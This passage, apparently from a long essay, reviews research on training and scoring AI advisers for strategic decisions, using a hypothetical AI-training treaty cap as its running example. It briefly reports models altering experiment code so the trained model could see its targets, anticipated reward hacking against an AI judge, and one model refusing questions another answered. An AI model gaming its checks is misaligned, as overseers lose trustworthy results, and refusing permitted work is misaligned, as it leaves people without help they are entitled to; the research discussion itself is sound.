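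On Kalshi, the trained model predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.5% of cases where the larger model had found a cause, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5. But those cases were selected with hindsight, and across all the Kalshi test cases the scores were 58.9% and 56.4%, respectively. On Polymarket as a whole, a forecaster that used only past prices predicted direction better than the trained model did. Yu and colleagues suspect that more of Polymarket's price changes come from traders reacting to the market itself.

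Other systems use such predictions to choose an action. In *Social World Models* (2025), an AI agent predicts how a role-played encounter might develop before deciding what to do. This improved results for most pairings of agent and predictor on a hard benchmark, by up to 18%. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the cabinet needs. It keeps several hypotheses about what each participant knows and wants, and predicts responses to each proposed action under each hypothesis. This would at least stop an adviser from settling too early on one account of the rival's leaders. But SocialDreamer doesn't train the underlying language models, and a better result in an encounter would not show that the hypotheses were true.

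### Actors who hide and adapt

An adviser could do well on all of these tests and still misread a government. Centaur was trained on data from tens of thousands of people, but only a few states could plausibly sign the cap, and a handful of people decide for each. Even hundreds of questions about the same few leaders would not be independent cases.

Leaders also have much more reason to hide their aims than survey participants do. A government that plans to cheat on a treaty will say it means to comply, just as an honest one will. Cicero's developers could train it on honest players because the orders at the end of each turn showed who had lied. For states, that evidence may come decades later or never, and the states caught cheating may differ from those that get away with it.

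The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists reflexivity as a distinctive property of social worlds, meaning that beliefs about a situation can change it. For example, a rival that learns how the cabinet's adviser judges sincerity can change its behaviour to appear sincere.

Suppose the adviser thinks there is an even chance that the rival would cheat after signing. The cabinet first asks for a trial visit to a data centre of its choosing. An honest rival would agree 80% of the time and a would-be cheat only 20%. If the rival agrees, the chance that it would cheat falls to

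(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

With the earlier payoffs and a 30% chance of a signature, the offer is then worth 23 − 54 × 0.2 = 12.2, so the cabinet should make it. If the rival refuses the visit, the chance of cheating rises to 80% and the cabinet should not make the offer.

Suppose the rival learns how much weight the cabinet gives to the visit. It moves its secret work elsewhere, and a rival that plans to cheat now agrees to the visit 60% of the time. The chance of cheating after agreement rises to 43%, almost exactly the level at which the offer stops being worthwhile. An adviser still using the old figures would report 20% and recommend the offer even though it was no longer worth making. More training on old cases would only make the adviser more confident in those figures.

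Developers can prepare for some of this by training the adviser against opponents that see its previous advice and earn rewards for misleading it. That would give the adviser practice with actors who respond to being modelled. The opponents would need to behave like people, or the adviser might learn tricks that work only on other AIs.

### What a developer can score

Ordinary predictions about a government's behaviour meet the five tests for verifiable feedback about as well as other forecasts do. Small commercial negotiations do better, because there are many of them and moves can be chosen at random, but nobody knows how much of the skill learned from them would carry over to treaties.

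Inferences about real leaders' aims usually fail the first test, because nobody observes the true aims. A developer could use historical crises for which archives later revealed what leaders were thinking, but famous crises are few, and a model may have memorised how they ended. Expert ratings are easier to collect, but they are proxy feedback, and training on them would reward an adviser for sharing the experts' mistakes about the rival.

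Testing an account of the leaders by its predictions helps only where competing accounts predict different things. If a sincere rival and a would-be cheat would both sign and both admit inspectors to declared sites, the cabinet can't use either event to tell which one it faces. The trial visit helps only while it is harder for a cheat to accept. The adviser can therefore help without knowing the leaders' aims, by looking for moves that would be easy for a sincere government but hard for a cheating one.

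## Generating options: feedback that depends on the evaluator

An adviser can help by thinking of useful options, such as a trial visit that a sincere government would accept more readily than a cheating government would. Developers find it hard to reward this because an option's value depends on forecasts of what would follow and on how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome. Any score for an option therefore has to come from other parts of judgment.

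### What a new option adds

If a decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected value, adding another to the list is worth

max(0, EV(new) − EV(best so far))

In the version of the cap example where the rival would cheat half the time after signing, the offer was worth −4, so the cabinet was better off doing nothing, which is worth 0. Suppose the adviser proposes asking a neutral state to sound out the rival in private. A private refusal costs 2 instead of 10, and nothing else changes. This is worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.15 × 80 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so the cabinet should try it. The decision has changed although nobody improved a forecast or revised the cabinet's values. But the 1.6 still depends on those forecasts and values. If the rival would cheat 55% of the time, the private approach is worth −1.1, and the cabinet should still do nothing.

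A developer can count options automatically and measure their variety with software that compares their meanings. But an adviser can raise both measures without helping anyone. It can propose the same cap at twenty different limits if it is rewarded for number, or add unhelpful options, such as merging the two states, if it is rewarded for variety.

People need help generating options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people working unaided missed many good alternatives, and that prompting them with their objectives produced more and better ones. Paul Nutt studied hundreds of decisions in organisations and found that managers often settled on an early idea, and that decisions tended to succeed more often when managers compared several. Nutt's result is a correlation, and organisations with the time to compare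 options may have had other advantages.

### More options or a better evaluator

Suppose the quality of an adviser's options follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the options are independent of one another. An evaluator scores them, and its scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality. If the cabinet picks the highest-scoring of *n* options, the expected quality of its choice is

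r × m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from the distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The factor *r* appears because an option that scores *s* standard deviations above average is, on average, only *r* × *s* better than average. The rest of its score is error.

| Evaluator's correlation with quality | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
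|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |

Doubling the evaluator's accuracy therefore improves the chosen option more than generating ten times as many options. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.3 would need nearly 600 options to match what one with an accuracy of 0.6 gets from ten. The weaker evaluator also greatly overrates the options it picks. Its top choice out of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the expected quality of that choice is only 0.75 standard deviations above average.

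Options from one adviser usually resemble one another, which lowers the gain. If both the qualities and the scores of any two options have a correlation of *c*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.75 it halves, and the best of 100 similar options is worth 0.38, less than the best of ten independent ones. The normal distribution is also an assumption. Where a few options are far better than the rest, as with start-ups, a long list is worth more than the table suggests, provided the evaluator can recognise those few.

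### Plans that look good

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a language model wrote business plans that appealed to investors. The researchers took ten plans submitted to a European start-up accelerator, gave GPT-3.5 each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest. Then 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan, without knowing who or what had written it. They scored the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, even though the researchers had corrected the founders' grammar and spelling. The advantage came from the plans that the accelerator had rejected, while the model's versions of the accepted plans did about as well as the founders' own. However, the founders had already chosen the problem, and nobody carried out the model's plans.

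In a second study, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average. This is not the *r* in the formula, because the judges could be wrong. If the judges' average had a correlation of 0.3 with eventual success, and the model's scores were related to success only through their overlap with that average, the model's *r* would be 0.52 × 0.3, or about 0.16.

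Measuring *r* directly requires comparing scores with results. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, did this with 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, to produce a ranking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking by money eventually raised. For human evaluators, including 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. If the formula roughly holds here, the best model choosing among ten options would do about as well as the best human choosing among a hundred (1.14 against 1.13). Thirty projects is a small sample, though, and crowdfunding results arrive within weeks and reflect what a crowd will pay for, so a model could predict them very well and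 still be poor at ranking treaty proposals.

A decision-maker with only weak evaluators can average several, which helps if their errors differ. If each has a correlation of *r* with true quality and ρ with each of the others, the average of *k* of them has a correlation of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Individual judges in the start-up competition agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about ρ = 0.25. If each judge's accuracy is *r* = 0.3, pooling four judges raises accuracy to 0.45, and pooling any number raises it to at most 0.6. Language models that learned from similar text might agree much more closely. At ρ = 0.8 and the same *r*, the limit is 0.34. Doshi and colleagues had encouraging results from pooling language models' evaluations of business models, but in the Kickstarter study no pool beat the best single model. The models may have made the same errors, or the weaker ones may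 have lowered the pool's accuracy.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Research ideas provide a harder test because someone can carry them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in language processing and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. The AI system had generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026), so its ideas had already passed a very large best-of-*n* selection.

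Before anyone ran an experiment, expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Reviewers of the finished projects gave the AI ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The difference between the final scores is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. Their effectiveness score dropped from 6.0 to 4.1, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.8.

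The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Those who read the finished papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed. Some AI ideas became less impressive because the researchers replaced a proposed study of human participants with an automatic one, but leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusion. Selection may explain part of the drop. If the AI system's ranking favoured the same superficial qualities that impressed the first reviewers, the ideas it ranked highest would have been the ones those reviewers overrated most.

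The study also provides a rough estimate of *r*. For the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was −0.09 overall and 0.17 for effectiveness. For the human ideas, the figures were 0.16 and 0.02. With only 24 AI ideas, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, and noise in the final reviews would also lower the measured correlation, so the true figure could be much higher. But if it is 0.17, the best of 100 options is worth only 0.43. A cabinet choosing among inspection schemes on paper has the same problem, because a scheme can read well and fail once inspectors try to count chips.

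### Training on results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reviewers with an automatic system that turns each idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. They asked models to improve a method for training a small model to do mathematics, and to find a faster way to train another small model.

One way to use the results was evolutionary search. In each round, the model was given earlier ideas and their scores, wrote variations on the successful ones, and proposed some completely different ones. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best solution from a graduate class. On the training-speed problem, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. It also beat picking the best of the same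 number of independent ideas on that problem. Reliable feedback can therefore improve the options as well as the choice among them.

Reinforcement learning worked less well. It raised the ideas' average score but not the best score. At the start of training on the speed problem, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. An idea whose code failed received no reward, so the model learned to propose changes that were easy to implement. The researchers briefly tried penalising similar ideas but saw no clear gains.

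Whether this loss of variety matters depends on the evaluator. Suppose two generators each produce ten options. The cautious generator's options average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the varied generator's average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator has *r* = 0.3, the option it picks is worth about 0.59 on average from the cautious generator and 0.46 from the varied one. At *r* = 0.9, the figures are 0.78 and 1.38. A laboratory that can test every idea should want variety, but a cabinet that can barely tell good plans from bad might do better with a short list of dependable ones. But a developer also needs good feedback to train a dependable generator.

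Business simulations can score strategies mechanically. In the *BBB Benchmark*, which Allen and McDonald describe in a 2026 paper, a model runs a battery company over several periods and divides its resources between the existing business and a new technology. The researchers disguise the names so that the model can't rely on what it has read about the exercise. According to the introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, models have improved greatly at the simulation, but the latest ones handle strategic uncertainty worse than earlier ones. As with board games, however, the designer decides which moves exist, so a high score shows skill at choosing among them more than at inventing new ones. The same limit applies to *CivWorldBench*, even where an adviser's plan improves play.

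### The pull towards familiar ideas

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues that language models are bad at inventing strategies because training makes common patterns in text more probable, and the procedure that picks each word mostly draws from the probable ones. A model can therefore recombine familiar ideas well, for example by suggesting a loyalty programme to a maker of home fitness equipment. But a strategy that gives a firm a lasting advantage has to be rare, and often contradicts what the industry believes.

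McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2007 it had no physical keyboard, removable battery or fast 3G connection, and it ran a slightly reduced desktop operating system behind a glass screen. Each choice went against industry opinion, and McBride argues that a model trained on everything written by 2006 would have suggested a better BlackBerry. But the example was selected with hindsight. Plenty of products that defied convention have failed, and an adviser that always recommended defying convention would have endorsed those failures along with the iPhone.

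McBride considers the objection that users can tell a model to reject conventional wisdom, and answers that they would not know which beliefs to reject. This is a good answer, but it moves the difficulty from generating ideas to evaluating them. Users can easily get unusual ideas from a model by asking many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a good option, 300 attempts will produce at least one with 95% probability. The evaluator then has to pick it out from hundreds of others, and an evaluator with conventional tastes will reject it.

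Some evidence suggests that evaluators favour familiar options. McBride cites research by Blohm and colleagues in which algorithms matched or beat angel investors on average but missed the extreme winners. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work showing that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do. If the same kind of model both writes and scores the options, it could bias the choice towards familiar ones at both steps.

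The best reply to the argument comes from Felipe Csaszar in the panel debate in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, although he directs it at other critics. He points out that people also learn only from the past, yet some of them have new ideas. He adds that AI need not work the way people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He expects AI to produce new ideas through the wide search and mutual criticism in his proposed system, and by combining language models with other predictive models.

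McBride claims that current language models will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. The scientific half of that claim has not held up. Si, Hashimoto and Yang cite an AI system that found new, efficient methods of multiplying matrices, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September 2026. But a computer can check an algorithm or a proof, so a system can try many ideas and discard the failures. These results support Csaszar's reply where checking is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about strategy, where checking usually isn't possible. Teppo Felin, who argues against Csaszar in the debate, suggests a more direct test using models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1913. Researchers could see whether such a model ever proposes an idea that people rejected at the time but later evidence supported. They would also need to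 count the rejected ideas it proposes that turned out to be wrong.

Even good ideas can be too similar. McBride cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' creative writing converged on common themes. Rating ideas one at a time would miss this, which is why *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the whole spread of models' ideas with that of published papers. In business, a strategy loses its advantage when competitors adopt similar ones. Csaszar answers that firms can use the same tool in distinctive ways, as Amazon and Google did with the internet. A cabinet negotiating a treaty needs originality less, and its rival may accept a familiar arrangement more readily. But if the rival consults a similar model, it could anticipate every option on the cabinet's list.

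### Options outside the question

Generated options do poorly on the five tests for verifiable feedback. The cabinet sees the outcome of only the option it takes, perhaps years later, and an option that nobody listed leaves no record. Results also depend on how well officials carry out the plan. An adviser can write a thousand options for one decision, but they all depend on the same facts about the rival, so they are far from a thousand independent cases. Ideas for research code do much better because a computer can run every one within hours. Even there, models sometimes altered the code so that the model being trained could see the text it was supposed to predict, and Si, Yang and colleagues had to prevent this.

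A developer could get somewhat better feedback from past decisions in which people thought of a good option late, much as the AI 2040 roadmap proposes testing models on what people knew in 2005. For example, the developer could give a model only what the oil company's engineers knew at the start and check whether it proposes paying others to refine the oil. This test would reward only options that somebody eventually thought of, but it would at least penalise a model that lists many options and misses the one that mattered.

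For the cap, the narrow question is whether to make the offer. That question rests on several assumptions, and dropping any one of them suggests another option.

| What the question assumes | An option without that assumption |
|---|---|
| The limit applies to each training run | Limit each state's total stock of AI chips |
| The agreement has to limit something | Require advance notice of large runs |
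| Both sides give up the same thing | Ease export controls in return for access to data centres |
| The cap is permanent | Agree a one-year cap that lapses unless both sides renew it |
| Only two states take part | Include the states that make the chips |
| Safety requires the rival's consent | Spend part of the lead on longer testing before release |

None of these is necessarily better than the original offer. For example, a limit on total chips would be harder to negotiate, and the cabinet would have little reason to prefer it if only very large runs could produce dangerous models. The limit becomes much more attractive if developers can get the same capabilities from many small runs, but an adviser has to think of that possibility before it can value the option correctly.

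## Finding crucial considerations: training on expert ratings of arguments

If developers can reach dangerous capabilities through many small training runs, the cabinet may be wrong to offer a cap on large ones, however well it designs the offer. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls a discovery that overturns a plan in this way a crucial consideration. He gives the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the careful work on direction was worthless.

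### What noticing one is worth

Suppose plan A looks worth 10 and plan B looks worth 8, but nobody has noticed a 20% chance that A goes badly wrong and is worth −20. A's expected value is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If an adviser points this out, the decision-maker switches to B and gains 4 in expectation. If the decision-maker can also find out in advance whether A would go wrong, it can choose A when A is safe and B when it isn't. This raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, which is 1.6 more than simply switching to B.

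The danger reverses the choice only if its probability is above 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. At 5%, A is still the better plan, with a value of 8.5, so pointing out the danger doesn't by itself change the choice. Investigating the danger would still add 1.4, so a developer who rewarded an adviser only for reversing plans would discourage some useful warnings.

Finding one crucial consideration and missing the next can leave the decision-maker worse off. Suppose the event that ruins A would do even more damage to B, making B worth −30. B's expected value is then 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.4. The decision-maker should have stayed with A, and an adviser that recommended B because it noticed only the danger to A has lowered the decision-maker's expected value by 3.6.

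Bostrom calls a series of such reversals a deliberation ladder. In one of his examples, someone wants to fund nanotechnology for its benefits to medicine and clean energy, then turns against it because it could produce new weapons. But if irresponsible people will develop it anyway, responsible people should develop it first. The next step is that responsible people may already be ahead, in which case more money only leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no clear reason to think the ladder ends where he stops.

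He suggests that ladders like this are less common in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of the long-term future. In a forum post, Cooper, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a similar point about AI safety. Much of the field involves reasoning about systems more capable than any human. There is no obvious set of past cases for this, and people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

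### Finding and judging

An adviser has to think of a consideration and then judge whether it is strong enough to change the plan. Outcomes provide very little feedback on whether the adviser thought of the right considerations. In the first example, A goes well 80% of the time, and a developer who judged by the result would then reward an adviser that never saw the danger. When A goes wrong, the developer learns that the advice missed something, but can't tell whether the adviser overlooked a risk or underestimated one it knew about. If the adviser overlooked a reason why B would have been far better, A could succeed every time and the developer would never learn that the advice was poor.

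Judging is easier to score, because experts can rate a written argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected such ratings to improve AI's conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions where nobody can check the answer and people have to rely on argument. They think people can rate arguments more reliably than conclusions, particularly when they see an argument in context. For example, two people may disagree about utilitarianism but agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

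Each item in the dataset has a position, a critique of it and expert ratings from 0 to 1. The experts rate how central the attacked point is to the position and how strongly the critique attacks it. They also rate the critique's correctness and clarity, how much of it is irrelevant and whether it sticks to a single issue, and they give it an overall score.

In one position, a moral conclusion is meant to follow from two factual premises: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since her moral beliefs can be true only if people ought to do what she thinks they ought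 to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Four to six experts independently rated 52 critiques, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, to test how far they agreed. On a weighted measure of disagreement, their first ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final average and their revised ratings were 0.06 to 0.07 away. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away. Experts with opposite views of one critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

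Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about what a text meant, and another was about how compelling an intuition was. The third was about whether the position had already allowed for the objection. This problem would often come up with strategic plans. If the cabinet describes its cap as a first step, one expert might say that it has already accepted the risk of small runs, and another that it has never thought about them. Some objections also depend on ethics, which may be even harder to rate. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that good answers in ethics may be partly specific to humans, not objectively correct.

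### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

A larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, now makes up most of an index of AI systems' conceptual reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published the first results in August 2026, in a collaboration between Redwood Research and Anthropic. The index combines three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Items counted | Weight |
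|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments, ideally as the experts did | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | 60% |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences, ideally without contradicting itself | 567 consistency checks | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% |

LMCA contains 2,140 expert ratings, since more than one person rated some of the arguments. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree with each other, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

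ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, with each question given to a separate copy of the model. For example, the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability that one of them is. Models wrote nearly 14,000 such checks, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers approved by hand. A program can compare the numbers, so the feedback is verifiable, but consistent answers can still be useless. A model that answered 50% to both questions in the example would pass the check, whatever the questions were about.

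Consistency checks could nevertheless help an adviser notice a consideration that it already believes but hasn't applied. Suppose an adviser says there is a 90% chance that the cap would make the world safer. Asked separately, it says there is a 70% chance that small runs can replace large ones, and that if they can, the cap has only a 5% chance of helping. Given those answers, the first probability can be at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 34%. The contradiction would show that the adviser had left small runs out of its case for the cap. But someone would first have to think to ask about small runs.

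DTBench covers situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. This could matter if the cabinet and its rival both consulted copies of the same model, because each copy's advice would then be evidence about the other's. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40% of the questions right. The full benchmark has another 130 questions about models' attitudes in such cases, which don't count towards the index because they have no objectively correct answers.

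Random guessing scores 0 on the index, and an ideal model should score about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so further progress on the index has to come mostly from the other two benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

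The steady rise suggests that models get better at judging arguments as their general capability improves, even though METR found that agents' strategic judgment lagged well behind their software skills. But a more capable model doesn't always score higher on the index. Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks and still scored below Opus 5 on the index, even though Opus 5 answered wherever Fable 5 refused.

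The index measures how well models judge arguments but not how well they produce them, which the cabinet also needs. The researchers have a method for testing production, in which one model writes a new argument against a position and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing arguments. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

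LMCA also depends heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Everyone else contributed only about 700 ratings in total. A model could agree closely with Cooper and share any blind spots she has.

The experts also rate how badly an argument damages a position, which isn't the same as whether it should change a decision. In the first example, an objection that lowers A's value by 3 is crucial because B is only 2 behind. If B were worth nothing, an objection could cut A's value by more than half and the decision-maker should still choose A. An adviser therefore has to compare a damaged plan with its alternatives, which LMCA doesn't require a model to do.

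### A judge trained on the ratings

Expert ratings fail the first of the five tests for verifiable feedback, because they are opinions and not observed outcomes. But they arrive quickly, since an expert can rate a short argument in 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take about nine working weeks. Each rating applies to one argument, so luck and other parts of the advice don't affect it. The arguments aren't fully independent, because many attack the same position and one person rated nearly all of them.

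The remaining test, whether a high score requires the skill, is a particular problem here. In the 2025 dataset, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) examined this problem by training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on LMCA's expert ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and its score was the average of the digits weighted by the probability it gave each one. The experts had supplied many ratings but few explanations, and writing out example reasoning would have taken them much longer. Training moved the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less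 than large ones.

The researchers measured error by comparing pairs of critiques of the same position. The error is zero if the judge ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, and the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses them. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. On critiques it hadn't trained on, the trained judge did better than the original model in all five ways of dividing the data. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In one division, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. A longer run of twelve passes, on only 262 critiques, reduced it to 0.053.

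Much of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, experts rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less. The untrained model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or more, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. The trained model scored none of them that high. Fluent or confident writing may have misled the untrained model, but the dataset's designers had also chosen some model-written critiques because other AI judges disagreed about them or overrated them.

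Rewording the critiques left the improvement largely intact, so the judge hadn't just memorised the original wording. Translating them into Mandarin gave mixed results, and the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. Longer training may help. A twelve-pass run reduced the judge's error in Mandarin from 0.084 to 0.055, but the researchers tried it only in a division where the judge had already improved on the original model in Mandarin. A judge could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as which objections usually appear in a debate. It might learn that an objection about enforcement is normally a good one against a treaty, and score it highly even when the treaty already solves the problem.

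It is less clear whether such judging draws on the reasoning that models learn from mathematics and code. In the 2025 experiments, extra reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Cooper and colleagues guessed that models had practised reasoning on problems with checkable answers and that the skill didn't generalise to arguments. In the later study's small comparison, reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, so the skill may have begun to transfer, but reasoning helped Qwen only slightly.

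The researchers did not use the judge as a reward model, which would mean training another model to write arguments that the judge rates highly. They propose this as the next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Even a low error rate could cause trouble when important objections are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 of an adviser's objections is important, and the judge gives top marks to all of those and to 29% of the bad ones. Only about 3% of the objections it accepts would then be important. Accepting none of 58 bad critiques is much better, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 5%, in which case only about one accepted objection in six would be important. Training an adviser against the judge would make this worse, because the adviser would learn to produce more of whatever bad objections the judge accepts.

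### Too many objections

An AI judge may agree with people about which objections are better and still accept far too many of them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying, while another copy revised the definition after each one. For example, defining a game as an activity done for fun fails for a professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game.

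Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. One counterexample to the idea that neighbours must live close by was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. Everyone, including Opus, rejected it, since two miles can be close in the countryside. But Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, citing psychologists and game theorists, while four of the five people said it wasn't a game.

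People disagreed with one another too, and Opus agreed with the majority about as well as they agreed among themselves. Its main problem was that it accepted counterexamples too easily. LMCA's score would not reveal this, because a correlation stays the same if a judge adds 0.2 to every rating. A judge can therefore rank objections perfectly and still be wrong about whether any of them is strong enough to justify abandoning the plan, which is what a cabinet needs to know.

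More rounds of criticism didn't help much either. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed three companies' models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. When Opus 4.5 played against itself, it judged 69% of its first objections valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in rounds five to nine. These figures are probably too high, because Opus was a lenient judge. Showing the models the earlier rounds made no clear difference.

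An adviser that repeatedly criticises and repairs its own plan could run into the same trouble, although strategic plans differ from definitions and newer models may judge better. It might find a serious flaw in the first round, then spend later rounds adding exceptions to answer unsound objections. The treaty setting the cap could end up with forty special cases and still leave small runs unregulated. A developer can discourage this by including sound plans in training and rewarding the adviser for leaving them unchanged.

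### Looking for known answers

To score how well a model searches for crucial considerations, a developer needs cases where those considerations are already known. One way to get such cases is the test in the AI 2040 roadmap that gives a model only what people knew in 2005. A developer could similarly give a model the record up to the signing of an old treaty and check whether the model raises the problem that later undermined the treaty.

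The model must not have learned the answer in training. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result from a trained model, along with the supporting results, paraphrases and chains of facts that would reveal it. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted assumptions and tools. The paper reports no experiments, and its first suggested cases are in mathematics and algorithms. Strategy would be harder, because removing the idea that states exploit the wording of treaties might require removing much of diplomatic history, which would make the model worse at strategy in general.

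Asking a model to reproduce unpublished research avoids most of this problem, since the model has never read it. But unpublished research is scarce, and each result loses its value as a test once it is published or used in training. With published work, a developer has to check what the model remembers. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one commenter suggests giving a model a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible. A model trained before the paper appeared could be given the same task, to show how much a model can guess without having read the paper.

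PreScience, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Chicago, provides far more cases by having models predict what scientists will do next, including who will work together and how much attention their results will receive. But a model that predicts researchers well may be poor at finding what they overlook, and a crucial consideration is often something most people in a field have missed.

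Tests that simply compare a model's answer with a known one also penalise the model for missing the consideration that historians later recorded, even if it finds another that is at least as important. Experts could rate the new consideration, but that would mean relying on proxy feedback again.

The overlap between two lists can still give a rough estimate of how many considerations both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose experts find 8 valid considerations about a plan and an adviser working separately finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The adviser has found half of the experts' list, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are about half of the total. That makes about 20 considerations, and the two lists together contain 14, so about 6 are missing.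 The true total is probably higher, because experts and advisers both tend to find the obvious considerations. A model that has read the experts' work will overlap with them even more, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Debate is another way to reward the search. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which one wins. In a debate about the cap, the copy arguing against the offer would gain by pointing out that small runs might escape it, and the other would gain by showing that inspectors could detect them. This would at least give one side a reason to look for what the other left out.

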